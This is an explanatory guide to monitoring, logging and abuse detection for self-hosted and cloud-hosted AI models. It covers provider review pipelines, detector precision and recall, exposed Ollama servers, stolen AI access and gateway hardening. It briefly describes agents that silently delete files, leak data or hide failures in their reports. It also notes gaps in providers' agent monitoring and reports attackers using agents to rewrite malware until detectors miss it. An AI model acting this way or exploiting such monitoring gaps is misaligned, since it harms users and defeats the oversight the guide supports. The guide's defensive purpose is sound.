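# Monitoring, logging and abuse detection for self-hosted AI systems under human oversight

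## Who can see what an AI system is used for

Monitoring an AI system means recording what people and programs ask it to do and what it answers, and searching those records for signs of misuse or malfunction. When an organisation uses a large language model through a hosted service, the provider does much of this monitoring. The provider runs the model on its own servers or a cloud company's, so it can read every request that customers send over the internet.

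In a self-hosted deployment, a model runs on servers controlled by the organisation that uses it. This is possible with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model answers) for anyone to download and run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) names two situations that call for local deployment: sensitive data that must stay on particular premises, and places without reliable internet. The operator is the organisation that runs the deployment and is responsible for its use. Nobody else receives the operator's traffic, which is often why the organisation chose to self-host, so nobody else will notice if someone uses the model to write phishing emails.

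### The path of a request

Suppose an employee pastes a contract into a hosted chat service and asks for a summary. The employer could record the text on the employee's computer if it manages the machine or built the chat application. Encryption then hides the text from the companies whose cables carry it. The text becomes readable again at the provider's gateway, a program that every request must pass through to reach the model. The gateway checks that the request comes from a valid account, and it can write the account, the time and the full text to a log, a stored record of events. The request then goes to the inference server, the software that loads the model and computes the answer. This server can also log whatever it receives and produces. The answer goes back the same way.

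Microsoft, which runs models from OpenAI and other developers in its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that they store neither prompts nor answers. A record of past use therefore exists only if some program around the model wrote one. Microsoft keeps some prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, and authorised employees may read those that its systems have flagged or that belong to a suspicious pattern of use. OpenAI cannot read them, and neither can other customers. A provider often does not know which individual is using the model. It sees the customer's account, and unless the customer passes on more than that, all of the customer's employees can look like a single user.

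A hypothetical company with 2,000 staff runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The model gets 50,000 requests a day. Staff send 30,000 of them through a chat window, an average of 15 each. The other 20,000 come from agents, which are models run in a loop that call tools, such as a file editor or a database, and act over many steps. There are 500 agent sessions a day of 40 steps each, and each step is one request.

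When an employee submits a contract to a self-hosted AI system, it travels through the company's gateway, if there is one, to the inference server and back without leaving the company. No outside provider handles the request, so no provider has a record of it. Whether the company has its own record depends on its settings. In vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, request logging is off by default. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. vLLM arguments reference* includes a tip to disable access logs, which list the connections made to a server, to reduce log volume in production. An operator who keeps the default and follows the tip may handle 50,000 requests a day and have no record of any of them, unless the gateway or the chat application keeps one.

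With agents, some of the activity happens off this path. At each step, the agent program sends the model the session so far, the model returns text that names a tool and what to do with it, and the program runs the tool and includes the result in its next request. A trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results in one session. A gateway can capture the model's instruction to delete a file and any result the agent program reports afterwards, but someone has to check the computer that held the file to confirm that it is gone. An administrator with full rights on the servers could also copy the traffic at any point or alter the logs later.

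### Open-weight models on a cloud company's servers

An organisation can also use an open-weight model without running it. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes two ways. In a serverless deployment, Microsoft hosts and manages the model, and the customer only sends requests. If content filtering is on, Microsoft's software screens prompts and answers for harmful content as they pass. Microsoft does not share this text with the model's developer, but it may share the customer's contact details and usage volume. With managed compute, the customer rents dedicated virtual machines and manages them itself. For monitoring, this is close to self-hosting on someone else's hardware.

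Amazon's cloud company, AWS, designed Bedrock, its service for running AI models, so that model developers cannot see logs or prompts. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS itself may run automated abuse detection and, in limited circumstances, store or review content, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

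Customers can ask for zero data retention, under which AWS does not store prompts and answers after processing. Some models are normally unavailable on those terms because their developers require human review. In November 2026 AWS's *Data retention* listed three such models, all versions of Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable. AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its own staff do any review, while Anthropic receives none of the content. Most models on Bedrock have no such requirement, so AWS staff may never look at the traffic of a customer who uses an open-weight model there.

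### What the developer of an open-weight model loses

Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer cannot see how that copy is used. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit request rates, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Tse and colleagues add that the developer cannot trace misuse back to its source. The developer has only indirect evidence, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions that people post publicly.

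*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. A developer can publish a corrected version but, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cannot guarantee that users adopt it. Hosted services differ only in degree, though. Tse and colleagues concede that a provider also has a limited view of what its customers finally do with the answers.

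An operator can take over monitoring its own deployment, but this does nothing against an operator who means harm, because whoever controls the servers can turn the logging off. Developers sometimes release filters together with their weights, but Casper and colleagues call these filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. They also report that people have fine-tuned (further trained) thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A criminal group running one of those models on its own machines has no reason to keep records for anyone. The company of 2,000 also can't see what an employee does with the same model on a laptop at home, because its monitoring covers only its own servers and the people and agents that use them.

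### Abuse, agent misbehaviour and error

Abuse is use that breaks the law or the operator's rules. It may come from an insider, an outsider who has gained access, or someone using hijacked credentials. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how an attacker who has taken control of a customer's identity on Bedrock sends prompts to the models or sells that access to others, while the customer pays the bill.

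An agent can misbehave without anyone intending harm. It misbehaves when it does things that its user did not ask for and its operator would not allow. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) mention agents that silently edit or delete files, leak sensitive information, make private data public, or conceal their own failures in their reports. An ordinary error is a mistake in work that the user did ask for, such as a hallucination (invented content presented as fact) or a call to a real tool with the wrong parameters.

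Deliberate misuse by an employee, unprompted action by an agent and a simple mistake call for different responses, but the first evidence of them can be identical. Suppose a company's log shows that an agent emailed a customer list to an outside address. The employee running the agent may have told it to, or the agent may have sent the list unprompted while working on a different task. The list may also have been meant for a supplier, and the agent got one letter of the address wrong. To find out which happened, a reviewer needs to see who started the session, what that person asked for, what the agent read and what each tool call contained. All of that is in the same trace. If the security team, the team responsible for the agents and the team that fixes bugs each kept their own partial log, they would duplicate much of this data, and any one of them might lack the entry that shows what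 happened.

*LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on log analysis, describes logs as a main source of evidence for debugging and monitoring ordinary software, and for handling and reconstructing incidents. It also notes that the most informative events are often rare or buried in high volumes of background messages.

### What oversight requires of a person

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when necessary to reduce risk. In a self-hosted deployment, much of this work falls to reviewers, who read flagged material and decide what it is and what to do about it.

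*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change what happens (causal power), know enough about the situation and the possible remedies (epistemic access), be able to stay attentive and carry out a decision (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Under the first condition, someone who can only watch, or whose stop button does not work, does not provide effective oversight. A reviewer who can read every trace but must ask another department to suspend an account, and wait for a reply, is close to that position.

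Logging mostly affects epistemic access, for which Gaube and colleagues list three requirements. The relevant information must be available, and the reviewer must notice it and interpret it correctly. If a log omits tool results, the reviewer doesn't have that information. The reviewer may miss a decisive line among ten thousand others, and a line shown without the request that led to it is easy to misread. Intervening then takes authority, skill, willingness to act, time and resources.

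The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them (European Commission, *Article 26*). High-risk is a legal category that includes many systems for hiring, for example, but an internal chat assistant will often fall outside it. The duty does not apply yet, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026).

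Time is the scarcest of these resources at the company of 2,000. Reading all 50,000 daily requests at ten seconds each would take about 139 hours, the full working day of some 17 people. Ten seconds is also far too short to review a step in an agent session. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material as dense, lengthy, rapidly generated and spread across components that can change or disappear. Software therefore has to select what the reviewers see.

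### Measuring a detector

A detector is any automated system that scores traffic for signs of abuse or misbehaviour. For example, a detector might examine 10 abusive requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and flag 8 of the abusive requests and 20 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of truly abusive cases that the detector flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
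- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive: 8 of 28, or about 29%.

Precision depends on how common abuse is as well as on the detector. If the same 1,000 harmless requests came with only one abusive request, the detector would still flag about 20 harmless requests and would have an 80% chance of catching the abusive one. Precision would drop to about 4%, even though recall and the false-positive rate were unchanged, and reviewers would open about 25 harmless cases for every abusive one they found.

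Recall is harder to measure than precision. Reviewers can calculate precision from the flagged requests in their queue, but abusive requests that the detector missed never reach them. The operator has to look for those in the traffic that the detector let through.

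## What hosted services detect and what they tell their customers

Hosted service providers run detectors over their customers' traffic, and their staff read part of what the detectors flag. The providers' public documents describe the steps and penalties in some detail but give almost no figures for recall, precision or how much text people read. An operator can copy the design from these documents but has to find its own thresholds.

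### Microsoft's abuse monitoring, step by step

Microsoft runs two systems on the traffic of the OpenAI models in its Azure cloud. The content filter checks each request separately while the user waits, and it can block the prompt or the answer. Abuse monitoring covers the customer as a whole over a longer period, to find recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of Microsoft's code of conduct.

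Both systems begin with classifier models that score the text and images in prompts and answers by type of harm and severity. Microsoft names four types for its content filter: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A polite phishing email fits none of these, so catching its author depends on other signals.

Microsoft then scores patterns of use with algorithms that consider how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get a model to drop its safeguards) count as a sign of intent. The score also depends on the trend and on how urgent the pattern looks. A novelist who pastes in one violent chapter might trigger a single high severity rating and still receive a low abuse score.

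Suppose the company of 2,000 used Azure instead of its own servers, and one employee made ten jailbreak attempts in a day. Those attempts would be one in 5,000 of the company's requests that day, but they could be two-thirds of the employee's own if that person's chat use was average. A score for the whole company might barely change, while a score for the employee would jump. Microsoft can only calculate the employee's score if the company tells it which requests come from the same person.

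Prompts and answers that the first two steps flag may get a second check. By default, a language model reviews a sample of them to confirm the earlier analysis and inform the decision about what to do. A person may take over when the model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or when automated review is unavailable. These reviewers are Microsoft employees who follow written guidelines and confirm or correct the finding. They work on secured computers, need a manager's approval for access, and, according to Microsoft, look up individual requests by ID number. This limits how much of a customer's business they see, but they may also have to judge a long conversation from a few pieces.

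Once the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or to fix the problem and keep it from recurring. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does nothing, or if the abuse is severe or keeps happening.

Some customers can apply to opt out of human review and of having Microsoft store their prompts for abuse monitoring. They must be managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Automated review may continue after approval, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review.

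### How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon differ

OpenAI describes a shorter procedure for customers of its API, the interface through which programs send requests. It began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5, and its enforcement currently concerns suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI may also act against a single end user, by holding back the answer while it runs more checks or, when it is highly confident of a violation, by blocking the user completely. It currently has no way to lift such a block.

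OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar procedure for models the company rates as a High or Critical cybersecurity risk. These checks sometimes flag legitimate security research because OpenAI is still calibrating them. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also checks each request, which can stop an answer partway through.

OpenAI monitors some agents for misbehaviour as well as for abuse. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automated system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions while transferring sensitive data, opening such data or making destructive changes. The review doesn't delay each action, so an agent may finish deleting a folder before the system stops the session, and stopping the session doesn't restore the folder. The system covers OpenAI's Responses API but not its Chat Completions API,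 so a customer could lose this protection by running the same agent through Chat Completions. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* describes the system only for the company's Astra models.

Anthropic's classifiers are copies of its own language model, Claude, prompted or fine-tuned to recognise specific types of violation. Several can run during one conversation. Anthropic uses their results to decide on enforcement, which can include changing how Claude responds to a prompt in real time. It combines the classifiers with human review.

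Google has three procedures, which Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets out.

- For most of Google's own models, classifiers run first, and Google may log a customer's prompts only if they find something suspicious. Authorised employees may then read the flagged prompts.
- For models that it designates as Google Frontier Models, currently one version of Gemini 4 with looser cybersecurity restrictions, Google may log prompts and answers without waiting for a flag. Software then looks for patterns in the logs, partly by comparing short, anonymised fragments of text.
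- For "Advanced AI" from other developers, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable and several OpenAI models, Google logs every prompt and answer. Both Google and the developer run automated tools over the logs.

Under the first procedure, Google may have no record of what a customer did before the first flag. The third lets an investigator review earlier requests that looked harmless at the time, if Google still has them. The drawback is that Google stores a great deal of text from customers who have done nothing wrong.

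By default, Google exempts customers who signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, but not those who only accepted the online terms, from prompt logging under the first procedure and from human review under the second. Microsoft's exemption also favours customers with their own account team, so on both clouds people may read the traffic of organisations that negotiate their own terms less than that of other customers.

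Amazon also monitors the most capable models most closely. On Bedrock, AWS stores Claude Fable traffic for possible staff review and runs automated abuse detection on all of it. For most OpenAI models, it stores only flagged traffic, also for automated detection. AWS has changed its approach to human review. An earlier version of the same document described its detection as fully automated, with no human access to prompts or answers.

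The same model can come with different terms on different clouds. AWS does not pass Claude Fable 5 traffic to Anthropic, whereas Google's customers must agree to share it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. OpenAI and AWS offer or plan arrangements, called Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that combine automated checks with storage the customer controls.

AWS stores flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock for later analysis, but it exempts four of OpenAI's open-weight models: gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content. It may still run automated detection on these four, as it may on any model in Bedrock. AWS gives no reason for the exemption. Storing the traffic would have limited value against a determined abuser, who could download the same weights and run them elsewhere. But an ordinary company that switches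 from a closed OpenAI model to gpt-oss within Bedrock loses a layer of monitoring.

All of these providers treat sexual images of children more strictly than other material. OpenAI scans images and files that customers upload, and keeps a suspected image for manual review even if the customer has zero data retention. Anthropic computes a hash (a short code derived from the file) for each image uploaded to the products it runs itself, and compares it with databases of hashes of known abuse images. AWS may block the request, store and review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearinghouse for such reports, or to another authority.

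### What the customer receives

A provider may hold a customer's prompts, the classifier scores for each one, the account's history and a reviewer's notes, but send the customer only a single email. AWS, for example, emails questions about suspected violations to the address on the account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. If that address belongs to a former employee, the company might not learn of the problem until its AI applications stop working.

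The notices can also be vague. OpenAI says that a message about possible cybersecurity or biological risk comes from an automated system and does not by itself mean the company has found a violation. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, one developer complained that neither a warning nor the reply to an appeal named the prompt or the rule involved. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens. Providers also have a reason to withhold details, since a precise explanation would help an abuser rewrite the prompt.

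An end-user identifier is a code that the customer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address, so that OpenAI can group one person's requests without receiving the name. The customer can still match the code to a person. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, a whole organisation may lose access because of one user if it sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only that user, after human review and warnings. At the company of 2,000, one employee's experiments with malware could, without identifiers, cut off chat for everyone and stop all 500 daily agent sessions.

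Customers need their own logs to investigate OpenAI's alerts about agents. A customer can register a web address to which OpenAI sends a message whenever its monitoring flags something. The message contains only an alert number, which the customer uses to fetch the details. These include the time, the model, the ID numbers of the request and answer, whether OpenAI registered a block, and one of four categories: possible unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity, or other. OpenAI also provides a short description of the category, except to customers with zero data retention. The alert includes no transcript, so the customer has to look up the ID numbers in its own logs to find out which agent did what. If it never stored those numbers, it can't trace the alert. OpenAI also warns that these alerts are not a complete audit history.

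A moderation endpoint is a service that scores text for different types of harm. OpenAI's is free, and customers can also request scores along with an ordinary answer. Anthropic offers free real-time filters on request (*API Safeguards Tools*). The customer decides what to do with the results. An organisation that runs its own model could send its users' text to OpenAI's moderation endpoint. OpenAI does not retain that text for abuse monitoring, but the text still leaves the organisation's servers, which may defeat the purpose of self-hosting.

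Azure comes closest to telling customers which of their users may be abusive. Its dashboard shows how many requests the content filter blocked, by category and over time. The dashboard was available in only five regions when Microsoft described it. A separate report lists potentially abusive users, with each user's identifier, an abuse score from 0 to 1, the change in that score, and the number and share of abusive requests in each category. To get the report, the customer must use a content filter, send user identifiers and connect its own database to store the results.

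The report covers users whose behaviour led to blocked content. Someone who writes convincing invoices for a fraud scheme may never trigger the filter, and so may not appear in the report. A security team member who tests the filter every morning can also get a high score, and only the customer is likely to know that person's job. Microsoft advises customers to check the report against other information before they restrict anyone.

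### Records that the customer must switch on

An administrator's audit log records who did what, where and when in a cloud account. It can show that someone used a model, but it doesn't include the conversation. On AWS, the audit service CloudTrail records each call to a Bedrock model. AWS warns that CloudTrail classes these calls as read-only, because they change nothing in the account, so investigators who search only for events that change something will miss them all. Other signs of a hijacked account include a request to raise its usage limits, which CloudTrail also records, and unusual activity that GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, can flag.

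According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, customers have to enable audit logs of model use. They then need a special role to view them. A customer who looks for these logs only after an incident may find that they don't exist.

On Bedrock, the customer has to separately configure content logging, which saves the prompts and answers themselves. AWS notes that attackers who use stolen credentials in an account with no existing AI application seldom set it up, so the victim may be able to prove that someone made thousands of calls but never learn what they asked for. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes similar logging that is off by default and that the customer enables separately for each model and project. Google then writes certain requests and answers to the customer's own database.

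Anthropic also advises its API customers to do much of the work themselves. It suggests that they store an ID for every call, assign IDs to users, and warn, slow down or suspend those who repeatedly break the rules. Bedrock customers can also save prompts and answers for their own evaluation. For the most thorough protection, Anthropic recommends having an internal team review prompts that Claude or a moderation service has marked as harmful. A self-hosting operator has to do much of the same work, as well as run the model.

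### Campaigns that providers caught

Providers publish threat reports about some of the abuse they stop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a group that Anthropic labels GTG-20006 and links to Russian espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, focusing on the Ukrainian government and military and on drone makers. It used Claude to register internet domains, set up phishing servers, break into accounts and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rewrote it until the products no longer did.

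Many of the steps resemble ordinary work. Administrators register domains and configure mail servers every day, and security teams test whether their products detect known malware. The sequence is far more suspicious than most of the steps on their own, which is a reason to score patterns as well as single requests. Anthropic's account of the case describes the group's methods at length but not the signal that first exposed the group.

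The same report describes criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They stole one victim's keys to AI services, then used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. During those weeks, their requests would have looked like they came from the victim. If the victim kept a log and someone read it, the victim was better placed than a provider to notice that none of its own staff or programs were sending the requests.

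Such reports show that monitoring can catch skilled attackers, but not how many it misses. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. If they had been the only abusive accounts it caught and another 100 had escaped detection, recall would have been 89%. If 8,000 had escaped, recall would have been 9%, but the analysis of the 832 would have been the same. A list of bans also does not show how many customers a provider suspended by mistake.

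The published cases aren't a random sample. Anthropic chose those in its September report because they were notable and novel, and says they are not typical misuse. Some may not have begun with a detector, since Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists leads from intelligence partners and public sources. A company that copied only the classifiers would not have those leads.

Each provider also sees only part of an operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The 2025 report of the same title describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, so OpenAI could see the prompts but not necessarily the videos.

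### What a self-hosting operator has to build

An operator can build its own version of most of these steps. It can put a classifier in front of the model, score each employee's requests over time, appoint reviewers and withdraw access. It also has some advantages over a provider. It can link each request to a named employee, check whether a strange prompt fits that person's work, and ask the person about it.

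When a provider discovers that one customer's account belongs to a fraud ring, it can search the traffic it holds from other accounts for the same methods. The self-hosting company of 2,000 sees only its own 50,000 daily requests, so an attacker who has already tried the same trick on ten other companies looks new to it unless someone shares a warning. The company also loses an outside check, because a provider can suspend a customer whose management ignores abuse or takes part in it.

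Who monitors an open-weight model on a cloud company's servers depends on who manages it. If the cloud company does, it can run classifiers and suspend the customer, though the gpt-oss exemption shows that it may monitor these models less. A customer who rents machines and runs the model on them has to build nearly everything in the last column of the table.

| Function | Hosted service | Open-weight model on a cloud company's servers | Self-hosted deployment |
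|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classification | The provider scores requests and can block them. | The cloud company may do this if it manages the model. On rented machines, the customer must add it. | **Build:** a classifier that every request passes through. **Cannot reproduce:** tuning on many customers' traffic. |
| Patterns across accounts | The provider can compare users and customers, within the limits of what it stores. | The cloud company can do this for models it manages, but may store less. On rented machines, the customer sees only its own users. | **Build:** scores for each user and agent over time. **Cannot reproduce:** a view of other organisations' traffic. |
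| Human review | The provider's staff read some flagged material. Some customers are exempt. | On Bedrock, AWS staff review only models whose developers require it. On rented machines, the customer appoints reviewers. | **Build:** a review team with access to logs. **Cannot reproduce:** reviewers who are independent of the organisation. |
| Suspension | The provider can block a user or the whole organisation. | The cloud company can cut off access to models it manages. On rented machines, the customer must also control its own users' access. | **Build:** a way to cut off a user, key or agent quickly. **Cannot reproduce:** a provider that can suspend the operator itself. |
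| Reporting of illegal material | The provider scans images for child sexual abuse material and may report it. | AWS does this on Bedrock. On rented machines, the customer must arrange it. | **Build:** detection, and a procedure for legal advice and reports to the authorities. **Cannot reproduce:** a provider that reports without being asked. |
| Audit logs | The provider keeps its own records. The customer may have to switch on the logs it can read. | The cloud company can log calls to models it manages. On rented machines, the customer must log requests to the model. | **Build:** records of users, requests, answers and tool calls. **Cannot reproduce:** a second copy in a provider's hands. |

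## Controlling access and tying each request to a person

Suppose the company of 2,000 logs all its model's traffic, and a detector flags a request for ransomware code. If the log entry shows only that the request came from the chat application, the company can't question the sender, check the sender's other requests or suspend the right account. It can only shut down chat for everyone or do nothing. It also can't score each employee's requests over time. An operator therefore needs to control access before it builds any detector.

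Requests can arrive without a user's name if they bypass the gateway and go straight to the inference server, or if they go through the gateway under a key that many people share.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama, a popular inference server, accepts connections only from its own machine by default. Changing one setting can open it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. Many other self-hosted AI tools come with logins switched off, according to The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026).

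In *Silent Brothers*, the security research group SentinelLABS describes searching for open Ollama servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines with an internet address) in 130 countries. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% of hosts appeared only once, so the number open at any one time was far below 175,108.

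Over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling in their responses, though this doesn't show whether any program was connected to run the tools. At least 201 servers ran standard prompts that remove a model's safety limits. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could find only the prompts that servers returned.

An open server is not proof that anyone abused it. Scans also miss servers on private networks, so they can't show what share of self-hosting organisations leave a server open. Some of the hosts found may be honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. In *Ollama Drama*, Censys suspected that many of the apparent Ollama hosts on an Amazon network were decoys because over 70% of them ran 49 or more services each. After excluding hosts with more than 45 services, Censys counted about 10,600 open Ollama services.

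Later counts vary widely. *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (LeakIX, 2026) reports that many of the open servers it found were on rented cloud machines. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) counted over 25,000 in April 2026 with a query that had found 1,139 the previous September, though better indexing by the search engine probably explains part of the increase. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on 10 November. Because the methods differ, these totals don't show whether the number of open servers is rising.

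Censys did find growth across a wider group of 44 AI products. The number of internet-facing systems running them rose from about 164,000 in October 2025 to nearly 268,000 in July 2026, according to *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026). That does not mean an attacker could break into all of them. But *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in another survey, only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had an HTTP login in front.

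Rapid7 also read each open server's list of models. On 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), it found signs that strangers had accessed them, such as models loaded from unknown addresses. Some of these list entries dated from June and were still there in November. This is stronger evidence of intrusion than an open port, but it doesn't show what else the strangers did. On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to files such as those storing passwords, though Cornelißen notes that this doesn't prove anyone obtained the files.

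### Theft of computing

Security researchers call the theft of access to someone else's model LLMjacking. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that the security company Sysdig observed in June 2026. Someone using a home or small-business connection in India sent requests to an open Ollama server for about eight and a half hours on 12 June, then returned two days later for three more sessions. The requests came from an automated hacking tool that used the model to make its decisions. The tool's most frequent task was extracting passwords and other secrets from files, which it ran well over 100 times.

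All the targets were on private networks, and Clark concludes that the person was still developing the tool. The tool's purpose is unclear and may have been legitimate, but it ran on stolen computing power. According to Clark, the owner of a server like this would notice a heavier load and an open port, but not the attack.

Attackers also steal keys to gateways and paid services. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that resold unauthorised access to AI services at discounts of 40–60%. The authors' honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026. On average, systems linked to the marketplace tested a server two to eight hours after public scanning activity, so criminals could catalogue a server the same day someone opens it for a quick test.

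Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, most of them attempts to find models, use stolen keys or read configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Honeypots show that attackers are looking for open servers, but not how many companies they have stolen from. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* covers a campaign that used real victims' servers to mine cryptocurrency. Most of the victims appeared to run vulnerable versions of AI software such as Ollama and LiteLLM, a widely used gateway.

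### Putting every server behind a gateway

An operator can close the direct routes and give each user an identity in six steps.

1. Find every model server. Clark advises operators to scan their own addresses for port 11434, which Ollama uses, as an attacker would. Other inference servers often use port 8000. Cornelißen recommends also testing from outside, for example through a phone's hotspot, and remembering rented machines that someone set up "just for testing". A server that doesn't answer may still be open through another port, an IPv6 address or a tunnel. The operator should scan from inside as well, because employees can reach servers that outsiders can't.
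2. Bind each server to a private address, so that it accepts connections only there. If the gateway runs on the same machine, the server can use 127.0.0.1, which other machines can't reach. Otherwise, it needs an address on an internal network. Docker, a program that runs software in containers, can undo this precaution. Ollama's sample Docker command opens the port to other machines, and Docker's traffic bypasses ufw, a common Linux firewall tool. The remedy is to publish the port on 127.0.0.1 only and keep Docker up to date.
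3. Put a gateway in front of the servers, and make it check who is calling. Ollama's documentation includes an example for the web server nginx, but that example only forwards requests, so the operator has to add the login.
4. Issue a separate credential to each person and each agent. Employees can use the company's existing login. Each agent should have its own key, with an expiry date and a named employee who is responsible for it. Replace all default keys too. In March 2026, Zenity Labs caught an outsider running a coding agent through a decoy gateway that accepted a default placeholder key.
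5. Set rate and token limits. A rate limit caps the number of requests per minute or day. A token limit caps the amount of text, which models process in pieces called tokens, so it also stops a user who sends a few enormous requests.
6. Block direct routes to the inference server with a firewall rule that lets only the gateway connect. To test the rule, try to connect from an ordinary laptop and from a machine that runs agents. Both attempts should fail. Limit the server's outgoing connections as well, so that an intruder can't load a model from an unapproved source.

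At the company of 2,000, chat users average 15 requests a day, so a daily limit of 200 would leave most of them plenty of room. The attack agent that Symantec caught had instructions to run for up to 100,000 steps, twice the company's daily traffic. Under that limit, a thief making one request per step with a single stolen chat key would need 500 days to finish. Agents need a different limit, such as a pause for approval after 200 steps if a normal session takes 40. Limits that are too tight could lead staff to borrow each other's keys or set up their own servers.

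The gateway is also an attractive target because it may hold the keys to every model and paid service the company uses. Microsoft (2026) observed attackers targeting a LiteLLM gateway. Censys reports that the number of LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet nearly doubled in nine months.

In October 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway that could let anyone with an account take it over, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities*. An intruder with that much control might also be able to tamper with the logs. LiteLLM had fixed both flaws by version 1.83.9. Check Point recommends updating, removing unneeded accounts and testing whether users with limited rights can exceed them. An operator can reduce the risk further by keeping the gateway on an internal network and requiring a VPN for remote staff.

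### Carrying a name through applications and agents

Many applications connect to a model through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the company's chat application does this, all 30,000 daily chat requests carry the same key. If a thief then takes over one employee's chat login and sends 300 requests overnight, the company may not notice, because 300 requests is 20 times the employee's daily average but only 1% of the application's daily total.

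The application can usually identify the employee, who had to log in to use it. The simplest solution is for the application to add a user ID to every request, as some hosted services ask their customers to do. But anyone who steals the application's key can invent an ID or use someone else's.

A signed credential is safer. When an employee logs in, the company's login system issues a short-lived credential that contains the employee's identity, the service it is valid for and an expiry time. The application attaches the credential to each request. The gateway checks the signature, which no longer matches if anyone has altered the credential, and records both the employee and the application. It rejects chat requests without a valid credential. Someone who steals the application's key can't impersonate an employee without also stealing a valid credential, which works only until it expires.

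An agent's request needs to identify both the agent and the employee who started it. Without the agent's name in the log, a reviewer may blame the employee for something the agent did unprompted. The reviewer also needs the employee's name to know whom to ask. When one agent starts another, the second should carry the original employee's identity and a link to the first session. For an agent that runs on a schedule, the log should name the employee responsible for it and mark the run as automatic.

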